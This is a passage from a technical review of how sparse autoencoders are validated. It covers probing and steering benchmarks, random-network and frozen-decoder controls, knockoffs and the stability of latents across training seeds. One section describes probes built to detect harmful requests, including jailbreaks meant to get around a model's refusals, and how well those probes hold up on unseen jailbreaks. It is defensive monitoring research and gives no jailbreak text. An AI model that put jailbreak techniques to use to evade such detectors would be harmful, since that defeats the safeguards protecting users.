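*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) compared SAEs with strong baselines on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines, basketball players and ungrammatical sentences. Most experiments used activations from layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B at the last token of each text. The SAE probes were logistic regressions on the 16 or 128 latents that differed most between the two classes. The baselines applied logistic regression and four other standard classifiers directly to the activations.

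They tested whether adding SAE probes to a practitioner's options would improve results. For each task, they picked the method that did best on validation data and recorded its score on separate test data, first choosing from the baselines alone and then from the baselines and SAE probes together. This avoids training many SAE probes and reporting whichever happens to do best on the test data. With plentiful, balanced data, an SAE probe did best on validation for 14 of the 113 tasks, and adding SAE probes slightly lowered average test performance.

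The researchers had expected SAEs to help more when data were poor, because a probe restricted to a few meaningful latents should have less opportunity to fit noise. They tested four such conditions:

- Scarce data: between 2 and 1,024 training examples.
- Class imbalance: between 5% and 95% of examples in one class.
- Label noise: up to half of the training labels flipped.
- Shifted data: test examples that differ systematically from the training examples, such as translations into another language.

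SAE probes gave no meaningful average improvement in the first two conditions, although the procedure chose them for up to 40 datasets. In the other two conditions, the validation data no longer resembled the test data, so SAE probes were compared directly with logistic regression. They did no better with noisy labels and often did worse on the eight shifted datasets.

In one of these failures, a latent labelled "mentions of living rooms" detected the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99 in English sentences, but only 0.64 after the researchers translated the sentences into French. It didn't fire on the French phrase at all. The label is too broad, but the latent may still capture a real feature, because the network could have one feature for the English phrase and another for the concept.

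Weak baselines can also make SAEs look useful. SAE probes that read only the last token beat the baselines 2.2% of the time. This rose to 19.6% when the SAE probes could use each latent's highest activation anywhere in the text, but fell to 8.7% when the baselines got a comparable advantage, a probe that learns which tokens to attend to.

SAEs seemed useful for finding faults in datasets, but logistic regression could also find the mislabelled sentences in CoLA, a standard collection of sentences marked as grammatical or not. An SAE latent for ungrammatical text often conflicted with CoLA's labels, and many of the disputed labels looked wrong. A majority vote of three language models differed from 25% of a sample of the labels. The latent was more accurate than logistic regression on the sentences with apparently wrong labels. But each sentence has only two possible labels, so any method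 that contradicts the original label on those sentences counts as right. On the whole test set, the two methods were about equally accurate.

### Detecting harmful requests

In a narrower test in 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team trained probes on Gemma 2 9B's activations to detect whether a user wanted help with something harmful. Some prompts contained jailbreaks, which are instructions meant to get around a model's refusals. The hardest test used prompts from different sources and jailbreaks that were absent from the training data.

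A linear probe on the activations reached an AUROC of 1.0 on ordinary test data and 0.999 on the hard test. No single latent could fit even the training data. Probes with about 20 latents fitted the training data and did well on the ordinary test, but were clearly worse on the hard one. The team suspected that their SAEs had been trained on too little chat data, but further training on conversations closed only about half of the gap.

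They also trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstruction, which avoids having to choose latents. These probes scored 0.002 lower in AUROC than probes on the original activations on the ordinary test, and 0.048 lower on the hard one. Extra training on chat reduced the gap on the hard test to 0.039. The SAE therefore failed to reconstruct some information that the probes needed, and the ordinary test alone would hardly have revealed this.

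This is good evidence that these SAEs were the wrong tool for the task, but weaker evidence that the dictionary was wrong. The linear probe scored 0.999, so even a perfect dictionary could at best have matched it. Smith and colleagues also note that "harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of a few of the network's concepts. Even if it is, a correct dictionary would also contain latents for misleading patterns in the training data, and nothing in particular keeps a sparse probe from using them.

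The SAEs did help clean the data. One of the best latents for separating harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks, which led the team to notice that only the harmless set contained questions. Removing such differences presumably helped the linear probe too, so the final comparison understates what the SAEs contributed.

The team gave research on improving SAEs a lower priority, citing this result and other groups' failures at probing, steering and unlearning. It still expected SAEs to help with investigating unexplained model behaviour. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) later described the team's wider move from trying to understand models completely to work that it can test on objective tasks.

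### AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested detection and steering for 500 concepts at each of two layers in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. The concepts came from the published labels of SAE latents. For each concept, GPT-4o-mini wrote example texts, and the supervised methods learned from 144 labelled examples. A language model gave each steered answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the user's instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so an answer rated 0 on any of them scores 0 overall.

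| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, which finetunes a small set of added weights | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, which learns one direction for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between average activations with and without the concept | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SAE latent with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
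| SAE latent chosen using the labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | not applicable |

Much of the SAEs' failure at detection came from the labels. Using the labelled examples to choose the latent, rather than relying on published latent labels, raised the score from 0.695 to 0.917. However, a classifier that only counted words scored 0.914 without access to the model's activations. A high detection score on this benchmark would therefore have been weak evidence that a latent matches something in the network.

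Choosing better detectors did not improve steering. The linear probe likewise had one of the best detection scores but a lower steering score than the SAEs. Comparing SAEs with prompting is rather unfair, since developers train these models to follow instructions. Steering with the difference between average activations is a closer comparison because, like SAE steering, it adds a single direction to the activations. It beat the SAEs in about 59% of comparisons, a clear advantage but much smaller than prompting's.

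Later work closed much of the gap in steering performance. Arad and colleagues got better steering scores by discarding latents with little effect on the output. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, instead replaced the latents' labels with topic tags, such as "baseball", that users had given to posts on eleven Stack Exchange forums. They matched latents to tags by their activity on the posts, dropped rare tags and latents with very low output scores, kept the 50 best matches, and chose a steering strength for each latent. On several forums, the latents steered Gemma-2-9B about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, but usually still less well than prompting.

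The comparison with LoRA favors the SAEs. Jørgensen and Hansen took LoRA's scores from Wu and colleagues, who had used different concepts. Prompting also improved with the new labels, probably because they were simpler, so LoRA might have improved too. In addition, the method starts with latents and keeps the concepts they match best, whereas someone who wants to steer a model usually starts with a concept.

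Their most useful result for validation was that leaving the output score out of the selection made only a modest difference. The remaining steps choose a latent and its label only by when the latent fires, which doesn't guarantee that amplifying it will produce the labelled topic. Amplifying it often did produce that topic, which is good evidence that these latents are coherent and that the network uses them. But they are the best matches from dictionaries of about 131,000 latents, and the typical latent may be much worse.

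### Whether readable dictionaries steer better

If auto-interpretability scores measured how well a dictionary matches the network, dictionaries with higher scores should also steer better. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, tested this with 90 SAEs, covering five designs at six sparsity levels on each of three models. They scored interpretability with SAEBench and steering with AxBench, using 100 latents from each SAE for steering.

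They compared the two rankings with Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. τ was 0.298, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.16 to 0.42. Ignoring ties, this means the more interpretable of two SAEs was also better for steering about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. τ was highest among the sparsest SAEs, at 0.54 for an L0 of about 50, and close to zero or negative for an L0 of 520 or more, although each of these figures comes from only 15 SAEs.

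Wang and colleagues then steered only with the latents whose amplification most changed the model's confidence in its next token. This raised the average steering score from 0.133 to 0.328 on Gemma-2-2B, with smaller proportional gains on the other two models. They report an average improvement of 53% over selection by Arad and colleagues' output score, but the averages Wang and colleagues give for the three models imply about 30%.

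They say the link between interpretability and steering vanishes after this selection. But the correlation they calculated, −0.07, is between an SAE's interpretability and its percentage gain from the selection, not its final steering score. If selection had doubled every SAE's score, interpretability would not have correlated with the gain, but its correlation with steering would have been exactly the same as before. The result shows that more interpretable SAEs don't benefit more from selecting latents, which is a much weaker conclusion.

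The original correlation still shows that a high interpretability score is a poor substitute for testing what latents do to the output. But it compares whole dictionaries, so it can't show whether an interpretable latent steers better than an uninterpretable one in the same dictionary.

### Finding concepts nobody specified

Probing and steering both start with a concept that someone has chosen. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that this explains the negative results. They say SAEs may be worse than other methods at acting on known concepts but are especially good at discovering unknown ones. By "unknown" they mean that the researcher can't say in advance which concept will answer the question, even if the concept is familiar.

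Their main example is a method for generating hypotheses, for instance about what makes people click on a headline. It trains an SAE on numerical representations of the headlines, selects latents that predict clicks, and has a language model describe them. The method produced more hypotheses that were statistically significant than topic models, prompting a language model, or selecting from the representations without an SAE. Human raters also found its hypotheses more helpful.

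In the other example, a language model wrote a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it" and whose second ended in "rabbit". Researchers used a close relative of the SAE to examine the model's activity just after the first line, and found active latents for "rabbit" and for words that rhyme with "it". This suggested that the model had chosen the rhyme before writing the second line, and interventions on the latents supported that explanation. A probe could also have tested for "rabbit", but only if someone had thought to look for it.

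The distinction fits the results that Peng and colleagues review, but they drew it after seeing those results, and not every case fits neatly. Finding a flaw in a dataset is a kind of discovery, and Kantamneni and colleagues showed that it can be done without SAEs. In one dataset, an SAE latent that fired on punctuation led them to notice that text written by AI usually ended with a full stop, while text written by people often ended with a space. They then ran an ordinary logistic regression classifier over 2.8 million tokens of other text and found that it also responded most strongly to punctuation. They still see an advantage in SAEs, which can separate several such patterns, while a single classifier would reveal only the most prominent one.

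Success at discovery is also limited evidence that a dictionary's latents are accurate. Peng and colleagues point out that once a latent has suggested a concept, researchers can label the data for that concept directly and no longer need the latent. A latent that misses half the headlines about protests can still lead someone to the correct hypothesis that headlines about protests get more clicks. SAEs can therefore be useful despite their faults, but a good hypothesis doesn't show that the latent behind it was accurate. The headline study provides even less evidence about a language model's own units, because its hypotheses are about readers. The couplet study is stronger evidence because the researchers intervened on the model itself.

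## Comparison with random dictionaries and random networks

Another way to check a score is to run a null control, which means repeating the analysis on a system that can't contain the structure in question. The score counts as evidence of learned structure only if that system scores clearly lower.

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time found places in its brain whose activity seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs, because the researchers had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports a similar result for a version of BERT with random weights. A simple probe on its activations could predict better than chance whether a film review was positive. Even a random network preserves some information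 about a review's words, and those words carry its sentiment. Better-than-chance accuracy on a trained BERT is therefore no evidence that it learned anything about sentiment.

Researchers can randomise either the network, to test whether a score depends on what the network learned, or the SAE's dictionary, to test whether the score depends on what the SAE learned.

### SAEs trained on random networks

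Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each ordinary model with four altered versions:

- Step 0: the model's original weights, before any training.
- Re-randomised: Gaussian noise replaces every weight matrix, with the same mean and variance as the trained weights.
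- Re-randomised except for embeddings: the same, but the model keeps its trained input and output vectors for tokens.
- Noise control: the trained model, but with a fresh random input vector every time a token occurs.

A given token always enters the network as the same vector in the first three versions but not in the noise control, so no latent trained on the control can detect a particular token.

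The SAEs were TopK SAEs with 32 active latents and 64 latents per activation dimension, and were trained on 100 million tokens. Llama 3.1 70B wrote explanations for 100 latents from each SAE, then judged whether marked tokens fit each explanation, a test called fuzzing. On Pythia-6.9B, the fuzzing scores for the trained and random networks overlapped, while those for the noise control were close to chance. Explained variance was also generally much closer between the trained and random networks than between either and the noise control. Training some of the SAEs on a billion tokens gave similar results.

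The noise control's low score rules out the simplest explanation, that any SAE would do well on this test. It also makes it unlikely that the scores came only from giveaways in the test format, like those Chen found.

In the smallest models, however, random networks scored noticeably lower than trained ones. Bricken and colleagues had also found a clear difference in their one-layer model, as had Karvonen and colleagues in chess models. Loss recovered is not useful for this comparison, because a random network predicts text badly whether or not an SAE replaces its activations.

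Latents from trained and random networks also differed in ways that the average scores did not show. In a step-0 network, one latent fired on the word "trainers" whether the passage was about tennis coaches, medical simulators or running shoes. Heap and colleagues measured how token-specific each latent was by the entropy of its activity across tokens, which is low when a latent fires on only one or a few of them. In trained networks, entropy rose with depth, but in random networks it was generally lower and did not rise in the same way. In random networks, latents that fired on a wider variety of tokens tended to have worse explanations. Only trained networks had latents that fired on many different tokens and still had accurate explanations.

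Single-token latents are easy to learn. The SAEs for Pythia-6.9B had about 262,000 latents, enough for several per token in the model's vocabulary of about 50,000.

Heap and colleagues suggest that some of the sparse structure comes from the text itself, since only a few of the many possible words and topics occur at any one point. Suppose the input is x = Dz, where z is a sparse list of what is present and the columns of D are directions. Multiplying by a random weight matrix W gives

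Wx = (WD)z

The directions have changed, but z is the same, so an SAE may still find z. Random networks may also create sparse structure of their own. When the researchers passed Gaussian noise through a small random network, the output was almost as easy to describe sparsely as the output for inputs that already had sparse structure. They did not determine which effect matters more.

So the SAE may be describing the random network accurately, because its activations do encode the input token. But a high auto-interpretability score doesn't by itself show that a latent represents something the network learned.

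### Dictionaries with a frozen half

Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained network and randomised part of the SAE instead. They compared fully trained SAEs with three restricted versions:

- Frozen decoder: the decoder directions are random and never change, so only the encoder learns.
- Softly frozen decoder: each direction can move, but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.
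- Frozen encoder: random weights determine what each latent responds to, and only the firing threshold and the decoder learn.

They trained these on layers 12 and 19 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 16 of Llama-3-8B, using 500 million tokens of web text for each SAE. The dictionaries had 73,728 latents for Gemma and 131,072 for Llama. All versions started from the same weights and saw the data in the same order.

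The restricted SAEs came close to the fully trained ones on all four of the paper's headline measures. They scored 0.79 against 0.85 on explained variance, 0.87 against 0.90 on auto-interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing with one latent, and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing facts with RAVEL. But these scores come from different restricted versions. The results for BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma, with an L0 of 160, show how much the versions differed:

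| Version | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Softly frozen decoder, similarity at least 0.8 | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Softly frozen decoder, at least 0.9 | 0.734 | 0.639 | 0.712 |
| Softly frozen decoder, at least 0.95 | 0.691 | 0.637 | 0.681 |
| Frozen decoder, uniformly random directions | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |
| Frozen decoder, random directions matched to the activations' covariance | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
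| Frozen encoder, uniformly random weights | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

No restricted version matched the fully trained SAE on everything. One frozen decoder nearly matched it on probing but was far behind on editing. The softly frozen decoder matched it on editing but was behind on probing. The probing gap was wider with five latents instead of one, where the fully trained SAE scored 0.849, the best frozen decoder 0.797 and the softly frozen decoder 0.723.

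The appendix compares two SAE designs with five restricted versions of each on all three layers, for 30 comparisons per measure. The fully trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 for explained variance, 21 for probing and 20 for editing. Each average covers only three training runs, so these tests could easily miss a real difference. On layer 19 of Gemma, for example, a gap of 0.806 to 0.758 in probing was not significant. The abstract's claim that the baselines "match" fully trained SAEs is therefore too strong.

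Most of the editing comparisons were also unlikely to show a difference, because an edit that does nothing would score about 0.5 and fully trained SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53 on layer 19 of Gemma and on Llama. One frozen SAE on Llama learned nothing (its explained variance was zero and its probing results were at chance), yet it scored 0.485 on editing. Only layer 12 of Gemma gives a useful comparison, and there the fully trained SAEs clearly beat the frozen decoders and frozen encoders, but not the softly frozen decoders.

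### What a restricted SAE can still learn

When an SAE's decoder is frozen at random values, its encoder can still learn when each latent should fire, and sparse probing and auto-interpretability scores depend only on when latents fire. Chanin confirmed this by shuffling the decoder directions of a trained SAE among its latents. Its probing and auto-interpretability scores stayed the same, while its RAVEL score fell from 0.697 to 0.290. An SAE with a frozen encoder is therefore a more appropriate control for probing and auto-interpretability. It did worse than the fully trained SAE on probing, and only about 30% of its latents had auto-interpretability scores above 0.7, where guessing would give 0.5.

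The softly frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds. A cosine similarity of 0.8 allows each direction to become

0.8 × (its random start) + 0.6 × (any perpendicular direction)

In Gemma's 2,304-dimensional space, a random direction typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.02 with any given feature. Training can raise this to about 0.6 within the limit. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of any latent starting close enough to reach a given feature exactly is below 10⁻³¹⁵. This is a fair argument against exact recovery, but a direction that points partly toward a feature may be good enough for editing.

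The results under stricter limits in the table support this reading. A minimum similarity of 0.95 still allows a learned component of about 0.31, and the editing score fell only to 0.681. Fully freezing the directions lowered it to 0.562 and cut explained variance from 0.691 to 0.430. A small amount of learning in the decoder therefore seems to make a large difference. Probing scores did not fall in the same way, which is expected because probing does not use the decoder.

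Korznikov and colleagues instead take the stability of probing and editing scores under tighter limits as evidence that these scores don't depend much on learned directions. They had noticed that one JumpReLU SAE reached an explained variance of 0.80 after 5% of its training, compared with 0.86 at the end, while most of its decoder directions had barely moved. They hypothesize that SAEs mainly learn to use nearly random directions efficiently. But they report how far the directions moved only for the first 10% of training, and the directions could move much further later with little effect on reconstruction.

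### Whether the SAE or the metric is at fault

When a restricted SAE scores about as well as a fully trained one, full training may add nothing of value, or the metric may not detect what it adds. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the metrics, not as a verdict on SAEs.

An untrained SAE helps to separate these possibilities. Chanin built one with a random encoder and decoder, and set its threshold so that its L0 matched that of a public SAE for Gemma-2-2B. It scored lower than the public SAE on all six benchmarks, including 0.694 against 0.790 on auto-interpretability and 0.291 against 0.697 on RAVEL. So SAE training does improve on a random SAE, and these metrics can detect the improvement.

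However, some scores are high even without learning. On sparse probing with five latents, the random SAE scored 0.744 and the trained one 0.858. Guessing gives 0.5, so the random SAE achieved about two thirds of the trained SAE's improvement over guessing. Among 16,384 random latents, a few will happen to correlate with almost any concept, and the probe selects those. A probing score of 0.75 is therefore not evidence for a dictionary.

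Korznikov and colleagues recommend training all three restricted versions alongside any new SAE design and reporting the gap on each metric separately. A fully random SAE would also be useful, since it needs almost no training and gives the lowest score a metric can be expected to produce.

### Knockoffs

These controls evaluate whole dictionaries, but researchers often want to know which individual latents are related to a task. If they test thousands of latents against a label, many will seem related by chance. The false discovery rate is the expected share of selected latents that have no real relationship with the label.

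Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, tried to limit this rate with knockoffs, a statistical method in which every latent competes with a synthetic copy of itself. (Enkhbayar calls this the first application of knockoffs to interpretability, but *Knockoffs-based False Discovery Rate Control and Simplification for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) cites an earlier paper that used them to explain image classifiers.) The procedure had four steps:

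1. Run 4,096 sentences from film reviews, each labelled positive or negative, through Pythia-70M and an SAE with 32,768 latents. Keep the 512 latents with the highest average activation.
2. Generate a copy of each latent without using the labels. The copies should have the same correlations as the originals, so that swapping a latent with its copy leaves the overall statistics unchanged.
3. Fit one logistic regression that predicts the label from all 1,024 variables.
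4. For each latent, calculate W, the size of its coefficient minus the size of its copy's coefficient.

If a latent says nothing about the label that the other latents don't, it is interchangeable with its copy, and W is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of latents with W below −t is therefore a rough estimate of how many uninformative latents have W above t. To keep the false discovery rate at or below 10%, the method uses the smallest t that satisfies

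(1 + number with W ≤ −t) / (number with W ≥ t) ≤ 0.1

The threshold was 0.158, and 129 of the 512 latents passed. So at most 11 latents had a W of −0.158 or lower, because (1 + 11)/129 is 0.093 and a 12th latent would have pushed the ratio above 0.1.

The 10% guarantee depends on the copies being realistic, and these were not. Enkhbayar drew them from a Gaussian distribution, which produces negative values and almost no exact zeros, whereas real latents are never negative and are often exactly zero (one of the selected latents was active only 5% of the time). The actual false discovery rate could therefore be higher or lower than 10%.

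Enkhbayar also concludes that the other 75% of the latents carry no signal about sentiment. The method can't establish this, because it limits false selections but not missed ones. If two latents carry the same information, each can look unnecessary when the other is in the regression, so the method might select neither.

Passing the test is evidence that a latent is associated with the label, but not that the model uses the latent, because the label describes the review rather than how Pythia processed it. A latent for the word "terrible" would help predict the label even if it had no effect on later layers, and the results of Heap and colleagues suggest that an SAE trained on a random network could have such a latent too. Enkhbayar acknowledges that the association need not be causal and suggests combining knockoffs with interventions.

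### Testing each latent against several controls

Neeraj and Sarkar (2026) combined interventions, random controls and a correction for the number of tests in *What does the Particle Transformer know about QCD?*, a study of a network that classifies jets, the sprays of particles produced in collisions at the Large Hadron Collider. They trained SAEs on the network's activations and on two controls. The first was an untrained copy of the network. The second was the trained network's activations with each of their 128 numbers shuffled separately across particles, which preserves the distribution of each number but destroys the combinations in which they occur.

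The SAEs left 0.6 to 6.5% of the variance unexplained in the trained network and 0.6 to 3.7% in the untrained one, so reconstruction error did not distinguish the two networks. Neeraj and Sarkar judged each latent by three requirements they had set before training these SAEs. Removing the latent had to change the network's output more than control edits did, the latent had to track a known physical quantity better than control latents did, and it had to reappear in another training run.

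The first version of the causal test compared each latent with directions drawn uniformly at random. This made the test too easy, and between 9% and 63% of ordinary latents passed when only 5% were meant to. Lee and colleagues had found the same problem with random directions in language models. In the revised test, a latent had to beat both random directions drawn to match the activations' covariance and latents from the shuffled control.

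| Share of latents that passed, after the last particle block | Trained network | Shuffled activations | Untrained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes the output | 7.5% | 0.37% | 0.27% |
| Tracks a physical quantity | 14.8% | 4.1% | 0.05% |

Of 12,211 latents, 917 passed the causal test, compared with about 45 expected at the shuffled control's pass rate. This is good evidence that the trained network's dictionaries, as a whole, contain latents that reflect what the network learned.

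Yet the researchers could not say which individual latents were genuine. The smallest p-value their causal test could produce was 0.0002, and about 2.4 of the 12,211 latents would reach it by chance. To keep the false discovery rate at 5%, at least 49 latents had to reach it, and only 21 did. After this correction, no latent passed all three tests. Even if the researchers had measured the smallest p-values exactly, at most one latent, which responds to muons, would have passed.

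The third requirement, a close match in another training run, was the hardest to meet. Before any correction, 259 latents passed both the causal and the physical tests, but 222 of them had no such match.

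## Whether repeated training runs find the same features

In the study of particle jets, most of the latents that passed the causal and physical tests had no close match in another training run. Such a latent could be an accident of one run, or the second SAE could have divided the same information differently. Researchers measure how often latents reappear by training the same SAE several times on the same activations, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights.

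### Pairing up latents from two runs

An SAE's latents have no fixed order. If someone shuffles them, along with their encoder weights and decoder directions, the SAE still computes exactly the same thing. Before comparing two runs, researchers therefore have to decide which latents correspond, usually by the cosine similarity of their decoder directions. Studies differ in how they use it:

- Nearest matching pairs each latent with the most similar latent in the other run, even if several latents share a partner.
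- One-to-one matching uses each latent once. The Hungarian algorithm finds the pairing with the highest total similarity.
- A threshold, usually 0.7, decides whether a pair counts as the same latent.
- A stricter rule also matches the encoder weights. A pair counts only if both matchings choose it and both similarities reach the threshold.
- Some studies use no threshold and report the average similarity of the matched pairs.

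A similarity of 0.7 is an angle of about 46 degrees, so two matched latents can still differ a lot. But such a match is very unlikely to occur by chance, because in 768 dimensions the closest of 16,384 random directions would typically have a similarity of only about 0.14 with a given latent.

Nearest and one-to-one matching give almost the same results. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026), the sets of latents matched by the two methods overlapped by 98%. Comparing encoders as well as decoders can greatly reduce the number of matches. In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) trained SAEs on images of handwritten digits. In one set-up, 48% of latents had a decoder match above 0.7 in another run, but only 1.7% passed the stricter rule that included the encoder.

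An average similarity is hard to compare with either figure because it doesn't show how many pairs pass the threshold. *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025) reports an average of about 0.80 for TopK SAEs on language-model activations. All pairs would pass if each had a similarity of 0.80, but only 60% would pass if 60% had a similarity of 0.98 and the rest 0.53.

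### How many latents two runs share

The best-known result using the stricter rule comes from *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025). Two TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents each were trained on an MLP in Pythia-160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. They shared only 42% of their latents. Two SAEs with about 131,000 latents each, trained on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, shared 30%.

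With nine SAEs for Pythia-160M, about 35% of the latents in a typical SAE had no match in any of the other eight. This share fell slowly as the researchers added runs, but a curve that levels off above zero fitted the trend much better than one that falls to zero.

Latents found in more runs had better explanations on average, but some unmatched ones were also easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its explanation had a detection score of 0.87. Its assigned partner in the other run had a similarity of 0.10 and seemed to respond to word fragments, often in foreign languages. Paulo and Belrose chose this example for its high score, so it isn't typical, but it suggests that a single run can miss coherent patterns.

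They conclude that an SAE gives a useful way of dividing up the activations rather than a universal list of features. The result shows that training can produce different dictionaries, but not whether the unmatched latents are errors, because labeling a latent shared or unshared based on two runs gives little information about that latent.

### The reappearance probability

Gerasimov and colleagues got a more precise measure by training 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents, 64 of them active at a time. They took one SAE as the anchor and counted how many of the other 95 contained a match for each of its latents, using nearest matching on the decoder alone. The reappearance probability is

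p = (number of other runs with a match) / 95

A latent found in 93 of the 95 other runs has a p of 0.98. The researchers call a latent stable if p is at least 0.95 and unstable if p is at most 0.05, or no more than four runs. About half the latents were stable and about a tenth were unstable. The average p across all latents was about 0.75. These results are more encouraging than Paulo and Belrose's, although the matching rule is looser and the dictionary smaller.

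Stable latents contributed much more to the reconstruction than unstable ones. The researchers removed random sets of stable latents from the reconstruction and, for comparison, four times as many unstable ones. Stable latents fire on 0.44% of tokens on average and unstable ones on 0.18%, so the larger sets of unstable latents fire more often in total. Removing the stable latents still lowered explained variance much more, and it worsened GPT-2's predictions much more when the reconstruction replaced the model's activations.

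The first of these results is partly to be expected, because training is more likely to settle on a particular direction when getting it wrong would increase reconstruction error more. The effect on predictions is better evidence that stability indicates something useful, because SAE training doesn't use those predictions.

Unstable latents tended to respond to spelling, such as words that begin with "Tor", while stable ones more often responded to phrases such as "so as to" or to groups of related words. Among latents with good explanations, the word "substring" appeared in 39% of explanations for unstable latents and 11% for stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% and 32%. In a test with 100 latents, GPT-5 told the two groups apart with 88% accuracy from the explanations alone.

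Gerasimov and colleagues also repeated the procedure on a GPT-2 with random weights. The share of stable latents fell sharply, even though many latents still had high auto-interpretability scores. Measuring stability can therefore reveal a case that those scores miss. But the control compares whole dictionaries, so it doesn't show that every stable latent in the trained model is something the model learned.

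### The same subspace with different axes

An unstable latent may have no match in another run even though the other SAE represents the same part of the activations. Suppose one SAE has three latents that point along the x, y and z axes. Another has these three instead:

(2, 2, −1)/3, (−1, 2, 2)/3, (2, −1, 2)/3

These directions also have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, so both sets span the same three-dimensional space. The point (1, 2, 1) is the sum of the first set's directions multiplied by 1, 2 and 1, or of the second set's multiplied by 5/3, 5/3 and 2/3. Both codes reconstruct the point exactly and use three latents. But no direction in one set has a cosine similarity above 0.67 with any in the other, so the two SAEs share no features at a matching threshold of 0.7.

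If the features sometimes occur alone, the data can determine which set of latents a run learns. The point (1, 0, 0) needs one latent from the first set, but it would need all three from the second, one of them with a negative activation. If such points are rare, or if the space has no natural axes, different runs may learn different sets.

Gerasimov and colleagues found signs of this in GPT-2. The directions of unstable latents were spread over fewer dimensions than those of stable latents, and the main dimensions from one run also accounted well for the unstable latents in other runs. A classifier trained on one run to recognise unstable latents by their decoder directions did almost as well on another, with F1 scores around 0.7.

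By the researchers' measure, the unstable latents' subspace covers about 450 to 500 of the 768 dimensions, compared with about 620 for the stable ones. Two sets of directions that each cover most of a space will overlap a good deal anyway, and the stable latents' subspaces also carried over between runs. The classifier is stronger evidence because it shows that unstable latents occupy a recognisable region that recurs across runs.

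To test whether a shared subspace could cause instability, the researchers simulated 32-dimensional activations, each the sum of eight features from a set of 100. The directions of 80 features were spread through the whole space, and the other 20 lay in a single plane. TopK SAEs recovered the 80 in nearly every run, but latents for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Even so, the subspaces spanned by these unstable latents were more similar across runs than expected by chance.

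Rotation within the plane can't fully explain this result. Every direction in a plane is within 45 degrees of at least one of four evenly spaced directions, which is close enough to count as a match, so the unstable latents probably also contained parts of features from outside the plane. The simulation still shows that features confined to a small subspace are harder to recover individually. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that other causes may produce unstable latents in real models.

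### The effects of SAE design and sparsity

Paulo and Belrose found that ReLU SAEs trained with an L1 penalty shared more latents across runs than TopK SAEs. Gerasimov and colleagues' results for GPT-2 agree:

| SAE design | L0 | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 91 | 0.856 | 76.4% | 0.6% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 61.9% | 5.3% |
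| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 60.2% | 3.8% |

ReLU SAEs are more stable than TopK SAEs, and their less accurate reconstruction at a similar L0 doesn't fully explain the difference. The ReLU SAE with an L0 of 91 explains about as much variance as the TopK SAE with an L0 of 32 but has many more stable latents.

Song and colleagues found the reverse on artificial data with 16 features in 8 dimensions. TopK SAEs matched the true features with an average similarity of 0.97, compared with 0.63 for standard SAEs, and also agreed more between runs. Those TopK SAEs had exactly as many latents as there were true features, with the correct number active at a time. Nobody can arrange this for a language model, so the results may not conflict. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, mention that studies may also disagree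 because their SAEs had different numbers of dead latents (latents that never fire).

In TopK SAEs, allowing more active latents (a larger k) makes the dictionary less stable. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) trained three SAEs at each of three sparsity levels on Pythia-70M and called a latent stable if it had a match in both other runs. After a billion tokens, 64% of latents were stable with k = 64, 56% with k = 128 and only 3.4% with k = 256. Most latents at k = 256 were dead, but even among those that fired regularly, only about 16% were stable.

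The uniqueness theorems suggest why k = 256 is so difficult. These activations have 512 dimensions, so any 513 directions are linearly dependent and the spark can't be more than 513. Guaranteeing unique codes with 256 active latents requires a spark above 512, so 256 is the largest k for which the guarantee is possible, even assuming perfect reconstruction.

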